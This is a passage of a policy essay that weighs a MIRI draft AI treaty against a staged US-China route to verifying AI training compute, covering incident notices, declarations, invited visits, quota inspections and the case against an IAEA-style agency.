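The MIRI draft sets up an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China. Any member state may request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the host must grant access within 24 hours of the council's approval, which is much faster than the procedure for chemical weapons. But the council can approve an inspection only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of an undeclared data centre on its own territory. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors.

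The veto would matter most for undeclared sites, where the IAEA has also had the most trouble. Inspectors would have continuing access to declared sites from the start, so the veto would matter less there.

The draft would let Washington and Beijing veto too much of what other countries do. Every run above 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either could withhold it. A company in Kenya that wanted to train a medium-sized model would therefore need permission from both governments, which might prefer it to buy an American or Chinese one. The draft provides for exemptions, such as those for medical technology and self-driving cars, but either government could veto these too. The draft also gives both governments everything the technical staff learn, unfiltered, so the staff could not protect other members' secrets from them.

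If the United States or China blocked an inspection, the other could still act alone. The draft permits "Protective Actions" on credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. These include cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware, though states should normally try sanctions and other measures first. The council would review each action afterwards, but a finding against either country would again seem to need that country's consent.

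Scher and colleagues argue that states would defend themselves in any case, and that written rules would deter cheating and help prevent misuse. They cite the Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent. But the IAEA lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after those strikes, which is a strong argument against their Protective Action clause. A strike on an American or Chinese data centre would also risk war between nuclear powers. The draft says members will not regard a proper Protective Action as a provocation, but few governments would keep that promise while under attack.

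The draft's authors accept that governments are not ready for such a treaty, and suggest building up to it from transparency and confidence-building measures.

### A staged route for the United States and China

This route has five stages, and its numbers are illustrative. The first stage would add duties to the channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026. Each government would have to report within 24 hours if an AI system developed on its territory broke into computers in the other country, and the other government would have to acknowledge the report within an hour.

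American and Chinese security experts laid some of the groundwork in recommendations that appeared that month in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that both countries would use the term for the same degree of machine autonomy. Neither government has endorsed the proposals. None of the measures the newspaper describes involves inspectors, despite the word "safeguards" in the headline.

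For the incident notices to work, each government would need an office staffed day and night, an agreed list of incidents, and a law requiring companies to report them to the government. Both governments would gain, because each would be less likely to mistake a malfunction for an attack. Either leader could block the stage by leaving the office unstaffed, and the US Congress could block it by failing to pass the reporting law.

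Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends a standing dialogue that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two armed forces discuss encounters at sea and in the air. It finds that such dialogues can last if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. But China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and the talks resumed only in 2024. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China-US Focus questioned the value of an AI hotline because of problems with earlier crisis channels. The next stage should therefore begin only after a year in which both offices have answered every notice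 and drill on time, including during an unrelated dispute.

In the second stage, each government would declare every January the size and dates of each training run of more than 10²⁶ operations carried out on its territory in the past year. Each would need a domestic reporting law. In the United States, an executive order would not be enough, because a president can revoke one, as Trump did in 2025. The governments would also need a common way of counting operations, such as the one in the MIRI draft. It counts them both in the number format the developer used and after conversion to a standard format, then takes the higher figure, so a company could not lower its total by changing formats.

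A two-state commission would receive the declarations, and from the first year a small technical staff would have a mandate to ask about inconsistencies. The government that feared it was falling behind would gain the most, because it could compare an official figure with its own intelligence. Other countries would gain something if the commission published national totals. Companies would probably resist, since the size of a training run suggests how powerful the next model will be, and security agencies could insist on leaving out military runs. Visits would begin after two rounds of declarations in which both governments had answered the staff's questions. A declaration that its author had corrected would be a better sign than one nobody had checked.

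Invited visits would come third. Twice a year, each government would invite the other's experts to a data centre of its choice, where they would count chips and try out equipment such as network taps. The visits would test whether the methods work and what information they leak. They would provide little evidence about whether the host was hiding anything elsewhere.

Before the first visit, the governments would need rules on what could be covered to protect secrets and on military work at the site, because the visits to Russian, American and British biological sites in the 1990s ended over access to military facilities. They would also need export licences because, as the MIRI draft notes, American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. A company could therefore break the law by explaining its equipment to a Chinese visitor. The company that owned the site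 or either country's intelligence agencies could also refuse. The visits would give engineers on both sides experience they cannot get from a laboratory test. Inspections would become compulsory once each side had spent several months trying to defeat the equipment and both still trusted the results.

In the fourth and hardest stage, each country would have to accept a fixed number of inspections a year at 36 hours' notice and could not refuse any within that quota. The requesting government would name the site, as governments do under the Vienna Document, and no council would vote on the inspection.

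Suppose each country declares 40 data centres and accepts six inspections a year. If one declared site is in breach and inspectors choose sites at random each year, they have a 15 per cent chance of picking it in the first year and about a 56 per cent chance over five years. With 20 inspections a year, the MIRI draft's ceiling for challenge inspections, those chances would rise to 50 per cent and about 97 per cent. A country could also use one or two of its six inspections on buildings missing from the other country's list, which would let it look for hidden chips without the suspect's permission.

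China has no binding arrangement for verifying its nuclear forces, as Asia Times points out, but both China and the United States routinely admit OPCW inspectors to civilian chemical plants. A quota limited to commercial data centres would be closer to those visits than to counting missiles, so China might still accept it, though it would not cover any chips the army had of its own.

The governments could make the quota politically binding, as in 1986, or put it in a treaty, which as few as 34 of the 100 US senators could block. Even without a treaty, the United States would still need legislation, because its officials cannot send foreign inspectors into a private building without the owner's consent or a legal power to enter. The government more worried about cheating would gain more from the inspections, while the one with the better technology, probably the United States for now, would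 risk more. Refusing an inspection within the quota would count as a breach, and the other government could respond by suspending its own inspections or restricting trade in chips.

A permanent inspectorate would make sense once the quota has run for a few years and the two governments have begun to disagree about their inspectors' findings, or once developers in a third country come close to the frontier. It would need a treaty, a budget, career staff and tested methods. Countries without large intelligence services would gain the most. Washington and Beijing would lose control over the evidence, and either could block the change by staying out. The treaty could avoid the defect in the MIRI draft by copying the rule for chemical weapons, which lets an inspection go ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it.

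### Whether there is time for stages

Some people who support the first stage do not want the later ones. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, think the dialogue should remain a modest exchange of technical practices rather than anything like an arms-control deal. In *China US launch AI dialogue*, a Chinese specialist calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends narrow steps, such as exchanges on testing and communication about incidents. Sun, in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, sees strong incentives to cooperate but cites the difficulty of verification and the lack of strategic trust.

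In Plan A, a scenario at the other extreme, the two countries agree to declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* calls such scenarios "wide-eyed" and contrasts them with the expectations of people who have negotiated with China.

One argument for moving quickly is that AI is improving fast. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete about half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, using a stricter success rate, estimated a doubling time of a little over four months.

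ICAO took about three years to get from voluntary aviation assessments to compulsory audits. If the length of task AI can complete doubled every four months, it would grow 512-fold in that time, from a day's work to about two working years' worth. The IMO took about ten years, which is too long for a useful extrapolation, since the same calculation gives a billionfold increase. Task length also does not directly measure danger. But if an AI agreement took as long as either to move from voluntary to binding checks, it would have to cover systems very different from those its negotiators had in mind.

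For an inspectorate, changes in the computation needed for a given ability matter more. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that improved algorithms cut it to a third every year. Suppose the United States and China spend one year on notices, two on declarations and two on invited visits before the first compulsory inspection. By then, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need

10²⁶ ÷ 3⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²³

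By the first compulsory inspection, after five years, a developer would need about 41 chips to do a job that takes 10,000 chips the same amount of time today. If the invited visits ran alongside the declarations, that inspection could come after three years, when training the same model would take about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or 370 chips.

The largest runs, meanwhile, may become easier to find. Belfield thought in 2024 that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations was possible by 2030, and that it would take tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, which satellites would be very unlikely to miss. Whether there is time for stages therefore depends on the agreement's purpose. If the United States and China want to check that neither is racing ahead at the frontier, inspections could still do that in 2031. If they want to prevent anyone from ever building a model with a given dangerous ability,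 five years is probably too long to wait, because small clusters would be able to build it by then.

MIRI wants the second kind of agreement, so its draft also bans research that would make AI more capable or cheaper to train. The draft's proposed checks include interviewing researchers and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Ideas are far easier to hide than data centres, and these checks would intrude on scientists' lives much more than counting chips does.

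The earlier regimes offer little evidence that trust must build up over many years. Europe's compulsory inspections came eleven years after the Helsinki rules, but mainly because Gorbachev had taken power. In *From Geneva AI security and US China dialogue* (Hass and Edelman), R. David Edelman, who has taken part in an unofficial US-Chinese dialogue on AI for seven years, said that "mutual anxiety" unites the two countries. That may be enough to start with. The equipment is a better reason for patience, because testing it against serious attacks takes time, but engineers can begin that work before diplomats agree on anything.

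Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the standard argument against restraint in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress quotes him but still urges the administration to discuss the pace of AI with China. Inspections could partly test his claim about what China would do. If only American companies paused, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months, according to the MIRI draft, so Bessent is right that a pause by one country would achieve little.

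The other fear is that governments will settle for the voluntary stages, as the members of the Biological Weapons Convention have for almost forty years. They could write the conditions for each later stage into the first agreement, but that might scare off the officials who want only an exchange of information. Announcing the conditions with the first declarations would be a reasonable compromise, because by then both governments would have something to lose if the process stopped. A deadline would also help. For example, the governments could agree to stop sharing declarations after three years unless visits had begun, though this could leave both with less information than before.

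### The case against a nuclear-style agency

The NPT does not require the five nuclear powers to accept IAEA inspectors, so an AI agency closely modeled on the IAEA would inspect Kenya and Norway but not the United States and China. People who propose an "IAEA for AI" usually have in mind an agency that inspects every country. The exemption is a decisive objection to copying the IAEA's membership rules, but not to using its inspection methods. The staged route answers this objection by starting with the United States and China.

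Like the IAEA, Belfield's agency would both inspect its members and help them use the technology. Countries accepted nuclear inspectors partly because they wanted help with reactors, and some of that help was misused. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. An AI agency that offered poorer members advanced chips could likewise help one of them build a dangerous model. Offering them access to finished models over the internet instead would be safer but would leave them dependent on the supplier.

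Nuclear arms control is in trouble. New START has no successor, and the 2026 conference to review the NPT ended without an agreed document. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that attempts to rebuild the old treaties are unlikely to succeed in a world with three leading nuclear powers and unresolved disputes in several regions, and that agreements on AI in the nuclear field are more promising. Frontier AI has two leading countries, which is closer to the Cold War pattern that produced those treaties. But the United States and China also have many unresolved disputes, and a well-designed agency would not protect an agreement from them.

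The IAEA also can do no more about a serious breach than refer it to the Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. No design removes this problem when the suspect is a great power. A chip embargo could hurt a country that depends on imports, but China makes some of its own chips, and nobody can impose an embargo on the United States. Against either of them, the realistic penalty is that the other stops restraining itself. The threat of this could deter a government that values the other's restraint, but carrying it out would end the agreement.

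### Two states or many

A US-China commission would be quicker to set up than a world body and would cover most frontier development. But it would lack a neutral expert to examine the facts, a weakness that the Krasnoyarsk dispute exposed. The two governments could reduce this risk by hiring technical staff from countries that both accept, such as Singapore, and letting those staff publish a finding even when the commissioners disagree.

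A wider body could start at the same time, through which the governments that signed the September Call would certify one another's regulators without waiting for Washington or Beijing. This would give them common reporting rules and trained staff that a future inspectorate could use. In the meantime, they would learn almost nothing from it about the most powerful models.

An agreement that starts with two states may never admit others. The two could share information about each other's models, set thresholds that suit their own companies and present the result as global safety. To prevent this, the agreement could give other states the right to join once they accept the same declarations and inspections, and could require the commission to publish its totals each year. Neither state has an obvious reason to offer such terms unless it needs something from the others, such as records of chip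 sales or cooperation against smuggling.

Taiwan would be the most awkward member of any wider body. It makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so inspectors would want its factories' records, but China does not regard it as a state. Scher and colleagues cite a nuclear precedent in which Taiwan, though not a party to the NPT, admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States. China has tolerated that arrangement for decades, but it might be less willing to accept one that gave the United States a formal role in supervising the chip supply.
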